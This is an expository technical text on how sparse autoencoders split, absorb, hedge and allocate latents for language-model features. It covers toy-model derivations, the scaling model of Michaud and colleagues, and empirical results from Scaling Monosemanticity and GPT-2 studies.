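*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proposes a training algorithm that can recover features only if a measure of their co-occurrence stays below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. In one experiment with 256 features in 48 dimensions and 2,048 latents, the threshold was about 0.06, and latents clearly matched individual features only below it. This number does not carry over to ordinary L1 training, which uses a different algorithm, but the result supports the commenters' general concern that features which fire together too often are hard to tell apart from the data alone.

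### A child feature that never fires alone

A composed latent usually needs an extra place in the dictionary because the two features also occur separately. It doesn't need one when one feature is the parent of the other, as "starts with S" is of the word "short". The child never occurs without the parent, so one latent can cover the parent by itself and another can cover the two together. This second, composed latent replaces the child's own latent.

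Chanin and colleagues worked out the downhill path from separate latents to this arrangement, including how the frequencies enter. Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's, both of unit length and orthogonal, and let a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 measure how much of the parent's direction the child's latent has taken in. The encoder rows and decoder directions are

$$w_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad w_2 = f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

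When only the parent is present, the latents have activations 1 and 0. When both features are present, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

Reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both fire and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent does, the expected sum of activations is

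$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

The penalty falls at a constant rate of $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ grows, so it is lowest at full absorption ($\delta = 1$) if the child ever occurs.

The construction lets $d_2$ grow to a length of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. If we hold decoder directions at unit length, the second activation must grow by the same factor, and the expected sum becomes

$$p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}.$$

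The sum still falls at every step, but the rate of decrease slows from $p_{11}$ per unit of $\delta$ at the start to $0.29\,p_{11}$ near full absorption. In the four-feature toy model of Chanin and colleagues, both features fire together on 5% of inputs and the parent fires alone on 20%. The expected sum for the two latents starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.25 in the original construction, or to 0.271 with unit-length directions.

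Shi and colleagues caution that such a path need not lead to the best dictionary. It does lead there when only these two features fire, provided that decoder directions have unit length and there is no decoder offset. Activations are never negative, so by the triangle inequality their sum is at least the length of the reconstruction. The loss on an input $x$ longer than $\lambda/2$ is therefore at least $\lambda\|x\| - \lambda^2/4$ for a dictionary of any width. A dictionary with one latent along $f_1$ and one along $f_1+f_2$ reaches that bound on both kinds of input. The proof does not extend to inputs on which unrelated features also fire.

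In the toy model, Chanin and colleagues used an L1 coefficient of only 0.00003, at which full absorption lowers the average loss by less than one millionth. It still appeared after training on 100 million activation vectors, presumably because reconstruction is equally good at every $\delta$, so no part of the loss penalizes it. A rerun with ten features in nine dimensions and a stronger penalty also produced absorption, which disappeared when the encoder and decoder shared their weights.

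Absorption does not depend on an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active latents per input on data with 12 features. Ten features fired independently, each on 15% of inputs. The parent fired on 40% of inputs, and the child fired on 60% of the inputs with the parent. The latents for parent and child again showed a clear absorption pattern. This may be because an average input contained 2.14 features, slightly more than two latents could represent separately. Using one latent for parent and child when they fire together reduces the average to 1.90, which is within the limit of two.

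### When the parent's strength varies

The $\delta$ construction reconstructs exactly only because its features have constant strength. If the parent's strength varies, a fully absorbed latent has the same problem as a fine latent whose detail varies.

Chanin and colleagues let the parent feature's strength vary slightly around 1 and kept the child's at 1. This produced what they called *partial absorption*, where the child's latent still included the parent's direction but the parent's latent often fired weakly alongside it.

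| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent's activation | Child latent's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent has a unit-length direction and an activation of 1.27, so if it reconstructs the child at strength 1, it must also add the parent at a strength of about 0.78. The parent's latent adds the rest, 0.22 or 0.12. It cannot subtract, so when the parent's strength is 0.75 it stays off, and the parent is reconstructed slightly too strongly.

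This is an intermediate solution, with $\delta$ at about 0.78. When both features have strength 1, the activations sum to 1.49, compared with 2 for separate latents and 1.41 for full absorption. The autoencoder therefore keeps most of the L1 reduction and can still correct for variation in the parent. Two latents are still active on that input, however, so this solution would not lower an L0 penalty.

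Partial absorption also affects how to interpret a latent. Someone who counts the parent's latent as active only above a threshold of, say, 0.3 would conclude that the parent is absent from all three inputs in the table that contain the child.

### When the child sometimes fires alone

Few pairs of concepts have a perfect parent and child relation, in which the child fires only when the parent does. In other pairs, the parent can fire alone, the child can fire alone, or both can fire together. With three latents, each case can have its own, and the composed latent for both lowers the loss however rarely they fire together. With only two latents, one case has no latent of its own.

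Suppose both dictionaries have a latent for the parent alone. The second latent represents the child in the separate dictionary and the combination of parent and child in the absorbed dictionary. The table below gives the losses on each kind of input at $\lambda = 0.1$. The last column shows an intermediate dictionary, in which the child's latent includes the parent's direction with $\delta = 0.35$.

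| Input | Separate | Fully absorbed | Partly absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.0975 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Both | 0.1950 | 0.1389 | 0.1672 |
| Child alone | 0.0975 | 0.5682 | 0.2010 |

The absorbed dictionary does badly when the child fires alone, because its only suitable latent is 45 degrees away from the child's direction. Activating that latent adds a parent that is not there, while keeping it off leaves the child out of the reconstruction. The best compromise is an activation of $1/\sqrt{2} - \lambda/2$, about 0.66, which still leaves a large error.

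Full absorption saves 0.056 on each joint firing and costs an extra 0.471 each time the child fires alone. It beats separate latents only if the child fires alone less than about 12% as often as it fires with the parent. Put differently, the parent must be present on at least 89% of the inputs that contain the child. In general, the ratio of solo to joint firings must be below

$$\frac{(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda - \lambda^2/4}{\frac{1}{2} - \left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\lambda}.$$

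For a weak penalty, the limit is about $1.17\lambda$, so a weaker penalty requires a more reliable relation. The limit is 1.2% at $\lambda = 0.01$, 5.9% at $\lambda = 0.05$ and 24% at $\lambda = 0.2$.

The formula does not depend on how often the parent fires alone, as long as it does so more often than the child. If the parent rarely fires without the child, it is better to keep the child's latent and leave the parent's solo firings without a latent. The same rule therefore applies to any two features of equal strength, using the solo frequency of whichever feature fires alone less often.

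The 12% figure comes from comparing only separate latents and full absorption, but the table shows that a dictionary between these extremes can have a lower loss than either. When the child fires alone 12% as often as it fires with the parent, we can compare dictionaries by adding the loss on a joint firing to 12% of the loss on a solo firing of the child. The sum is about 0.207 for both separate latents and full absorption, and 0.191 for the intermediate dictionary.

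Some mixing lowers the loss at any ratio. If a small amount $\delta$ of the parent's direction enters the child's latent, the penalty on joint firings falls by about $\lambda\delta$, while the error when the child fires alone rises by about $\delta^2$. When $\delta$ is small enough, the penalty falls by more than the error rises. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the best $\delta$ is about 0.09 when the child fires alone 50% as often as with the parent, 0.35 at 12%, and close to 1 at 5%. Absorption under L1 therefore increases gradually as the child fires alone less often, with no sudden change at 12%.

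Chanin and colleagues saw this kind of mixing when the child fired with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. On inputs with both features, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 and the child's at 1.05, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 0.3. When the child fired alone, its latent fired at 0.95, wrongly adding some of the parent to the reconstruction.

The amount of mixing depended on the penalty. In another run with the same 95% relation, an L1 coefficient of 0.005 gave partial absorption, with activations of 0.61 and 1.07 when both features fired. A coefficient of 0.02 gave full absorption. The parent's latent stayed off, and the child's fired at 1.40 with the parent and 0.70 without it. These are close to the $\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$ we would expect from a latent halfway between the two directions.

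The formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. For a 95% relation, it predicts that full absorption has a lower loss than separate latents only above a coefficient of about 0.045, and that the best intermediate dictionary contains less of the parent than the trained ones did. The software may have scaled the loss differently, or training may have settled on a dictionary with more absorption than the lowest-loss one. The threshold is therefore more useful for judging the direction in which each quantity shifts the outcome than for predicting the result of a given training run.

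With an L0 penalty of $\mu$ per active latent, the change is more abrupt, because partial absorption still leaves two latents active on joint firings and so doesn't reduce the penalty. Full absorption reduces the penalty by $\mu$ on each joint firing but adds an error of $\frac{1}{2}$ each time the child fires alone. It therefore gives a lower loss than separate latents if the ratio of solo to joint firings is below about $2\mu$, or 20% at $\mu = 0.1$.

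The number of features that fire at once can matter as well as how often they do so. *HiPACE* (2026) analyzes a group of children with directions $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is a shared parent direction and each $r_i$ is a detail orthogonal to the others and to $v$. If $k$ children fire together, $k$ child latents reconstruct the input exactly at a cost of $\mu k$. A single latent along $v$ costs $\mu$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper or equal when

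$$\alpha^2 k + \mu \le \mu k.$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, this takes two children firing at once if $\alpha^2 = 0.05$ and ten if $\alpha^2 = 0.09$. If $\alpha^2$ is 0.1 or more, it never happens. *HiPACE* also calls this "absorption", but here the parent's latent replaces the children's, the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues observed. The result also assumes that the shared direction grows stronger with every child that fires. If the parent had the same strength regardless of how many children fired, the $k$ child latents would add too much of the shared direction, and the comparison would have to include that error.

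## Which concepts divide first when latents are limited?

A trained dictionary has no latent for many concepts and combinations of concepts. We can rank these candidates for a new latent by multiplying how much the latent would lower the loss each time it fires by how often it would fire. By this measure, a common concept can split before a rare one has any latent. The rankings in the next two subsections come from arithmetic on the earlier toy examples, not from an experiment.

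### What the next latent is worth

Consider again the concept with two equally common variants, at a distance $c$ on either side of a shared direction, and suppose that it appears on a fraction $p$ of inputs. Replacing its broad latent with two fine ones takes up one more place in the dictionary. Averaged over all inputs, the split lowers the loss by

$$p\left[c^2 - \lambda\left(\sqrt{1+c^2} - 1\right)\right].$$

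The same place could go to a feature of strength 1 that has no latent yet. If the feature fires on a fraction $q$ of inputs, its new latent lowers the loss by

$$q\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

Adding a latent for a missing feature usually reduces error more per firing than splitting a concept does, because the missing feature's whole squared length counts as error, while an unsplit concept leaves an error of only $c^2$. Splitting can still reduce total error more if the concept is common enough.

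The table applies these formulas at $\lambda = 0.1$ to a common concept with a small spread ($c = 0.3$), a rarer concept with a large spread ($c = 0.8$) and a single feature that is even rarer. The dictionary starts empty, so each concept needs a broad latent before it can split.

| Use of the next latent | How often it helps | Gain each time | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad latent for the common concept | 10% | 0.9025 | 0.0903 |
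| Broad latent for the rarer concept | 1% | 0.9025 | 0.0090 |
| Splitting the common concept | 10% | 0.0856 | 0.0086 |
| Splitting the rarer concept | 1% | 0.6119 | 0.0061 |
| Latent for the single feature | 0.5% | 0.9025 | 0.0045 |

The common concept splits before the rarer one, even though its variants are much more alike than the rarer concept's. Both concepts split before the single feature gets a latent. If the rarer concept appeared on 0.9% of inputs instead of 1%, the common concept would split before the rarer one got even a broad latent.

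The smaller a concept's spread, the more common it must be relative to the missing feature to split first. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a concept with $c = 0.8$ splits first if it is at least 1.5 times as common as the missing feature. The ratio rises to 3.8 at $c = 0.5$, 10.5 at $c = 0.3$ and 95 at $c = 0.1$.

The gain from splitting also depends on how evenly the concept's appearances are divided between the variants. If one variant makes up a share $r$ of them, a broad latent leaves an error of roughly $4r(1-r)c^2$ when $c$ is small. Splitting off a variant with a 10% share therefore gains only about 36% as much as an even split. Other things being equal, we should expect a concept to divide into large parts before small ones split off.

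The ranking describes the best dictionary at each width, not the order of events in one training run. Researchers normally train each width from scratch, and training may not reach the best dictionary. Adding one latent at a time can also miss cases where several additions together free a place in the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has latents for three colors and three shapes, and every input has one color and one shape. Giving blue squares and blue circles their own latents takes up two more places. Giving blue triangles one as well takes up none overall, because the "blue" latent then has nothing left to fire on and its place can be reused.

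### Where composed latents rank

A latent for two features that fire together also takes up one of the limited places in the dictionary. By the earlier comparison, it gives a larger gain than a latent for a missing feature only if the missing feature fires less than about 6% as often as the pair fires together at $\lambda = 0.1$, or less than about 41% as often at $\lambda = 0.5$.

A stronger penalty can therefore reorder the list. Suppose two features have their own latents and fire together on 5% of inputs. At $\lambda = 0.1$, adding a composed latent for the pair lowers the average loss by 0.0028, less than any entry in the table. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it lowers the loss by 0.0115, more than splitting the common concept (0.0068), splitting the rarer concept (0.0050) or adding the single feature (0.0028).

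When the sparsity penalty is weak, composed latents add little value, and so do dedicated latents for some missing concepts. If two equally strong latents can already rebuild a concept by firing together, a dedicated latent saves only part of the penalty.

### A model of the whole dictionary

Michaud and colleagues extend this kind of comparison to all features at once. They adapted their model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which studies how a neural network of limited size should divide its capacity among clusters of data that each require different behavior. The best division gives all the capacity to the largest cluster until adding more there would help less than giving some to the next largest.

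In the autoencoder version, latents take the place of capacity and features take the place of clusters. Each feature occupies its own subspace, which can have one dimension or several. The model assumes that:

- the subspaces of different features are perpendicular;
- each latent fires only when one particular feature is present;
- the latent's decoder direction lies within that feature's subspace.

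These assumptions let us calculate the loss of each feature separately. The sparsity penalty is a sum over latents, and each latent belongs to one feature. The errors on different features are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squares add up. The expected loss is therefore

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of inputs on which feature $i$ fires, $n_i$ is its number of latents and $N$ is the width. $L_i(n)$ is the lowest average loss that $n$ latents can reach on the feature when it fires. The concept with two variants counts as one feature here, and the gains in the table are the drops in its loss curve multiplied by $p$.

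The model makes strong assumptions, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features are not perpendicular and that absorption violates the model. Composed latents also violate it, because their decoder directions do not lie in any single feature's subspace. The model can therefore describe how splitting one concept competes with representing another, but not how composition competes with either.

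In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, so only its first latent lowers the loss. The best dictionary of $N$ latents has one for each of the $N$ most common features, and widening it adds latents for rarer features in order of frequency but never splits a concept.

This case can still reproduce the smooth improvement researchers see as dictionaries grow. Suppose the frequency $p_i$ of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so frequencies fall faster when $\alpha$ is larger. Giving feature $i$ a latent lowers the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. If the $N$ most common features have latents, the rest contribute a loss proportional to $\sum_{i>N} p_i$, which falls approximately as $N^{-\alpha}$.

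### Concepts that can use many latents

In the model, a feature can split across several latents when latents after the first keep reducing its loss. Michaud and colleagues focused mainly on *feature manifolds*, which are features whose values lie on a curve or curved surface instead of along one direction. The circle that dozens of latents shared in their earlier experiment is a simple example.

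Language models seem to contain such shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B's activations for ages, temperatures, days of the week and colors. They found smooth curves and surfaces on which nearby points had similar meanings. When they gradually moved the activations from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

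To find out how many latents each feature should receive, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on every feature falls as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents given to that feature. When $\beta$ is small, extra latents keep reducing the loss slightly even after the feature has many. In Brill's theory, the corresponding exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension of the data manifold, so the loss on a higher-dimensional manifold falls more slowly.

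In the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot lower the total loss. One more latent must therefore bring the same gain wherever it goes. If we treat the number of latents as continuous and call this common gain $\nu$, then for every feature that has latents,

$$\beta p_i n_i^{-(\beta+1)} = \nu.$$

Solving for $n_i$ gives

$$n_i = \left(\frac{\beta p_i}{\nu}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}} \propto p_i^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}.$$

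More common features receive more latents, but not in proportion to their frequency. A feature that is 100 times as common as another receives about 80 times as many latents at $\beta = 0.05$, 10 times as many at $\beta = 1$, and about 3 times as many at $\beta = 3$. The ratio is small at $\beta = 3$ because the common feature's loss soon becomes too low for more latents to help much.

The same formula shows how finely the best dictionary divides each feature. If one latent fires each time the feature appears, the average latent for feature $i$ fires at a rate proportional to $p_i/n_i$, and hence to $p_i^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, if one feature is 100 times as common as another, its latents fire only about 1.25 times as often as the rarer feature's latents, so common concepts divide until their parts are nearly as rare as the rarer concepts.

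### When splitting holds back new concepts

Combining this result with the frequencies $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ gives $n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = (1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$. The last feature represented is the one that would receive about one latent. Its frequency rank depends on whether $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is larger.

| As the width $N$ grows | If $\alpha < \beta$ | If $\beta < \alpha$ |
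|---|---|---|
| Features with a latent | Grow as $N$ | Grow as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |
| Loss | Falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ | Falls as $N^{-\beta}$ |
| Frequency of the rarest feature with a latent | Falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ | Falls as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ |

The first two rows come from Michaud and colleagues, and the third follows from the first.

If $\alpha < \beta$, the loss on each common feature soon becomes small, and a steady share of new latents goes to features that had none. If $\beta < \alpha$, most new latents still reduce the loss more by representing common features, so the number of represented features grows more slowly than the dictionary. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide represents only about five times as many features, and about a third of all latents represent the most common feature at any large width.

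Michaud and colleagues call the second case pathological because the dictionary's loss keeps falling while it misses many features that it has enough latents to represent. They also simulated a milder version in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all others were single directions. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

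We can roughly reproduce this figure by setting the gain from the last latent on the manifold equal to the gain from representing one more feature. At $\beta = 0.05$, the manifold should have about 97 million latents, leaving latents for 2.9 million other features. The last latent on the manifold lowers the loss very little each time the manifold appears. But the first feature without a latent is about 5 billion times rarer than the manifold, so representing it would lower the average loss no more than that last latent does.

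### Which case do trained dictionaries fall under?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or manifold shapes in a language model, but they give rough estimates of both exponents.

To estimate $\alpha$, they sorted the latents of two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, by how often each latent fired. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, firing frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of $-0.74$ in one dictionary and $-0.57$ in the other. They took this to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponds to one feature.

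That reading does not match their formula. It makes frequencies proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so the measured exponents imply an $\alpha$ between about $-0.43$ and $-0.26$, while their derivation assumes a positive $\alpha$. If we extend the derivation to these values, $\alpha$ is smaller than any possible $\beta$, and the number of represented features grows in proportion to width.

However, this correction is weak evidence that dictionaries avoid the pathological case. Heavy splitting also makes latents fire at more similar rates, as the calculation at $\beta = 0.05$ showed, so it would produce a shallow slope even if the features' frequencies fell steeply.

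Their other estimate of $\alpha$ is based on how quickly language models improve with size. If a model improves by learning features in order of frequency, its rate of improvement should reflect how quickly the frequencies fall. Two published measurements of this rate imply $\alpha$ values of 0.07 and 0.34, though Michaud and colleagues call this approach highly speculative.

To estimate $\beta$, they trained autoencoders on the surfaces of spheres of different dimensions. The loss on the higher-dimensional spheres was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for spheres of dimension 6 to 8. Both estimates of $\alpha$ from language-model scaling are larger than this, so if real manifolds were like these spheres, dictionaries would be in the pathological case.

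As on the circle, when the points also varied in strength, the loss soon levelled off at about two latents per dimension. These latents probably form axes, with one latent for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative. The loss of JumpReLU autoencoders levelled off at about the same point, so the effect does not depend on an L1 penalty. Once a feature has these few latents, further ones are more useful for other features. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the pathological case, since earlier work had found such variation in strength in real feature manifolds.

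They also looked for crowded decoder directions, which we would expect if many latents shared a low-dimensional manifold. Few latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries had a near-duplicate, though some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor. They checked these latents in one dictionary, and the nearest neighbor of each never fired over 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or letters. In a dictionary for the image model Inception-v1, many more latents had close neighbors, but these could simply be duplicates, which an L1 penalty barely discourages.

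A lack of near-duplicates is good evidence against crowding on a circle, where about 26 evenly spaced latents are enough to bring neighbors to a similarity of 0.97. It is weaker evidence against crowding in more dimensions, because even ten thousand directions scattered over a sphere in eight dimensions are roughly 20 degrees from their nearest neighbors, a similarity of only about 0.94.

Bhalla and colleagues studied more directly how dictionaries represent manifolds, and they distinguish *capture* from *tiling*. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold and fires together everywhere on it. In tiling, each latent covers one region. The levelling off at two latents per dimension resembles capture, while the latents that divide a circle among them are an example of tiling.

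In a synthetic test with known manifolds in 128 dimensions, Bhalla and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active per input. With fewer, each manifold's representation broke up among unrelated groups of latents, and with more, many redundant latents fired on each point.

In trained language models, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of capture and tiling, which they call *dilution*. The latents divided some parts of a manifold more finely than necessary and covered other parts redundantly. Common manifolds may therefore use up more latents than they need, even if the orderly tiling in the pathological case never occurs. Dilution also casts doubt on the allocation model's assumption that training finds the best use for each latent.

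### How common must a concept be to receive a latent?

Both cases of the model predict that a wider dictionary has latents for rarer concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tested this relationship in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of Sonnet, using the same L1 coefficient for all three.

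To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming the concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The language model then described the texts on which each latent fired, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept or part of it. Because a latent for part of a concept was enough, the test measures when a concept first gets a latent, not when it splits.

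The researchers compared the results with how often each concept's name appeared in text similar to the training data. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. The counts are imperfect for names with other meanings, such as "lead".

More common concepts were much more likely to have a latent, and the larger dictionaries included rarer ones. In each dictionary, the chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million latents in use, so its threshold was a little below one mention in 12 million tokens. The threshold was similar across the four categories. After adjusting for the number of latents in use, the curves of this chance against concept frequency were nearly the same for all three dictionaries.

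If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents in use to get its own latent. The language model's activations can still carry information about a concept that has no latent of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City.

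Michaud and colleagues note that this agrees with their simplest case, in which features receive latents in order of frequency. But the agreement doesn't show whether common concepts take up too many latents. The threshold falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in one case and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the other, so a threshold close to $1/N$ implies only that the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is close to zero. Between 1 million and 12 million latents, a value of 0.05 would move the threshold by about 13% relative to $1/N$, which would be hard to detect with a few hundred concepts.

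The size of the dictionary may not have been the main limit either. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The language model could list all of London's boroughs, but the researchers could find latents for only about 60% of them. In an ideal dictionary, some of the inactive latents would have represented the missing boroughs.

One possible explanation is that a concept has to appear in the training data a certain number of times before a latent can learn it. Templeton and colleagues assume this when they estimate how much data a larger dictionary would need. If the assumption is correct, the threshold depends on the amount of training data. A threshold near $1/N$ could then appear without any competition for latents, because larger dictionaries were trained on more data.

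Splitting and new concepts also appear together in the same three dictionaries. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart near the San Francisco latent in the smallest. The largest dictionary had eleven latents for San Francisco but none for some London boroughs, as the ranking predicts if San Francisco is much more common in the training text.

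### When slightly stronger features crowd out weaker ones

A feature's strength, as well as its frequency, can determine whether it receives a latent before another feature. For a missing feature of strength $s$, the gain from a latent is $q(s - \lambda/2)^2$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature of strength 1.1 gives a 22% larger gain than an equally common feature of strength 1. If two groups of features are equally common and latents are scarce, every feature in the stronger group should receive a latent before any in the weaker group, even if the difference in strength is small.

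*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* reports a similar pattern, called *feature occlusion*, in GPT-2 Small. It uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Each sentence has one repeated name and one name to predict, and any of 216 names could fill either role.

The researchers studied an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, near the end of the model. The vector that determines where this head attends contains both names. Removing either name's contribution changed the model's preference between the two names by about the same amount. To measure the strength of each name, they averaged this vector over all sentences with the name in a given role and subtracted the overall average. Names were slightly but consistently stronger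 when they were the name to predict than when they were the repeated name.

The researchers then trained autoencoders with up to 8,192 latents on these vectors and varied the L1 coefficient over a hundredfold range. They counted a name as found if some latent matched it with an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines the share of the latent's activations that fall on the name with the share of the name's appearances that activate the latent. Many of the dictionaries had a latent for nearly every name to predict, but none had latents for more than 22 of the repeated names.

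To test whether strength was the cause, the researchers subtracted part of each predicted name's direction from the vectors and trained new autoencoders. As they subtracted more, more of the repeated names and fewer of the predicted names had latents. This is stronger evidence than the original difference in strength, because the sentences and the frequencies of the names stayed the same.

They also built a toy model by adding two random vectors, one from a stronger group and one from a weaker group. The groups' average strengths matched those of the two kinds of name. The autoencoders easily found a separate latent for each strong feature but had more difficulty with the weak ones. This difference was measured at a strict F1 threshold of 0.9, and it shrank and eventually disappeared at lower thresholds.

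The ranking correctly predicts which group gets latents first, but it doesn't explain why the other group got so few. Latents were not scarce, since the widest dictionaries had 8,192 of them and the two groups contain only 432 name features in total. The same kind of dictionary also used ten or more latents for a single two-way distinction, the order of the names. A strong L1 penalty is also an unlikely explanation, because the number of repeated names stayed low even at the weakest settings.

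Interference between names may be part of the explanation. The vectors have only 64 dimensions, so the directions of 432 names must overlap. A latent for a weak feature then receives more unwanted input relative to its own signal, so it has more difficulty firing on one name alone. This would explain why the difference in the toy model appeared under a strict threshold but not under a looser one.

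The repeated names may also be better represented than the count suggests. The researchers' overall impression was that the latents tended to represent small, overlapping groups of names. A name in several of these groups can be identified from the combination of latents that fire, but it would not count as found because no single latent matches it well.

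## What does a latent do when the dictionary is too narrow to split it?

The rankings so far counted the whole squared length of a feature without a latent as error. That is correct if the feature is unrelated to the ones that have latents. But if it tends to fire together with a feature that has a latent, that latent can lower the overall error by including a little of the missing feature in its output. This reduces the error on some inputs and increases it on others. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this hedging, and study it in *Feature Hedging*, first with a single latent and then in language models.

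### One latent for two features

The researchers placed two perpendicular features of strength 1 in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with only one latent. The first feature fired on 25% of inputs. They varied how often the second feature fired with and without the first.

| Relation between the features | Second fires when first is present | Second fires when first is absent | How much of the second feature the latent contained |
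|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | About a quarter as much as of the first |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A positive amount, slightly smaller |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | A negative amount |

With independent features, the latent matched the first feature exactly. The second feature appeared in the decoder offset (or *decoder bias*) with a strength of 0.2, equal to the feature's firing rate. An offset of strength $\beta$ leaves an average squared error of $0.2(1-\beta)^2 + 0.8\beta^2$, which is lowest at $\beta = 0.2$. This offset is wrong on every input, but it reduces the average error from 0.20 to 0.16. The researchers compare it to a latent that is always on, which makes it a parent of every other feature.

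The parent and child pair would produce absorption in a dictionary with two latents. With only one latent, the child's direction entered both that latent's encoder row and its decoder direction, in roughly equal amounts. A higher L1 penalty did not remove the child's direction. The child never fires without the parent, so a latent that also responds to the child does not fire on any additional inputs.

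For positively correlated features, the latent was a mixture at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but matched the first feature at 0.1. The second feature fired alone on 7.5% of inputs, and a mixed latent also fires weakly on those, so a strong enough penalty can give it a higher total loss than a latent that matches the first feature. The researchers add that the penalty prevents mixing only if the correlation is low enough.

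When the features were anti-correlated, the latent subtracted some of the second feature, because that feature was less likely than usual to be present when the latent fired. A higher penalty did not help either, since subtracting a feature in the encoder never makes a latent fire more often.

When the researchers added a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both features perfectly in the correlated and anti-correlated cases, even at the low penalty of 0.001. The mixing therefore came from the shortage of latents. The earlier arithmetic for two features that sometimes fire together does predict that a little mixing should remain under any L1 penalty, but only about 0.0003 for the positively correlated pair.

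The forum post that preceded the paper, also titled *Feature Hedging*, describes a larger test with 20 features and five latents. Five of the features fired on about 25% of inputs and were uncorrelated with each other, while the other 15 fired on about 10% and had random correlations. The latents mainly represented the five common features, but each also contained parts of the others. When the researchers raised the firing rate of the less common features to 15%, those parts became much larger.

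### Why squared error favors a mixture

To see where the best mixture lies, consider a parent direction $f_1$ and a child direction $f_2$, perpendicular and of unit length. As before, $p_{10}$ is the probability that only the parent fires and $p_{11}$ the probability that both do. The autoencoder has one latent and no offsets, and its encoder row and decoder direction are the same unit vector $l$, an arrangement called *tied*. It reconstructs an input $x$ as $(l \cdot x)\,l$, so its expected squared error is

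$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - l^\top M l, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} p_{10}+p_{11} & p_{11} \\ p_{11} & p_{11} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first term does not depend on the latent, so the error is lowest when $l^\top M l$ is largest. The unit vector that maximizes it is the top eigenvector of the second-moment matrix $M$, which is the direction $M$ stretches most. The off-diagonal entries of $M$ equal $p_{11}$, so the top eigenvector lies exactly along the parent only if the two features never fire together.

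If we write the latent's direction as $f_1 + t f_2$, apart from its length, the eigenvector condition becomes

$$p_{11}t^2 + p_{10}t - p_{11} = 0, \qquad t = \frac{-p_{10} + \sqrt{p_{10}^2 + 4p_{11}^2}}{2p_{11}}.$$

The forum post gives an equivalent equation. If the parent fires alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%, then $t \approx 0.30$. If we swap the two rates, $t \approx 0.85$, and the latent lies almost midway between the parent and the child.

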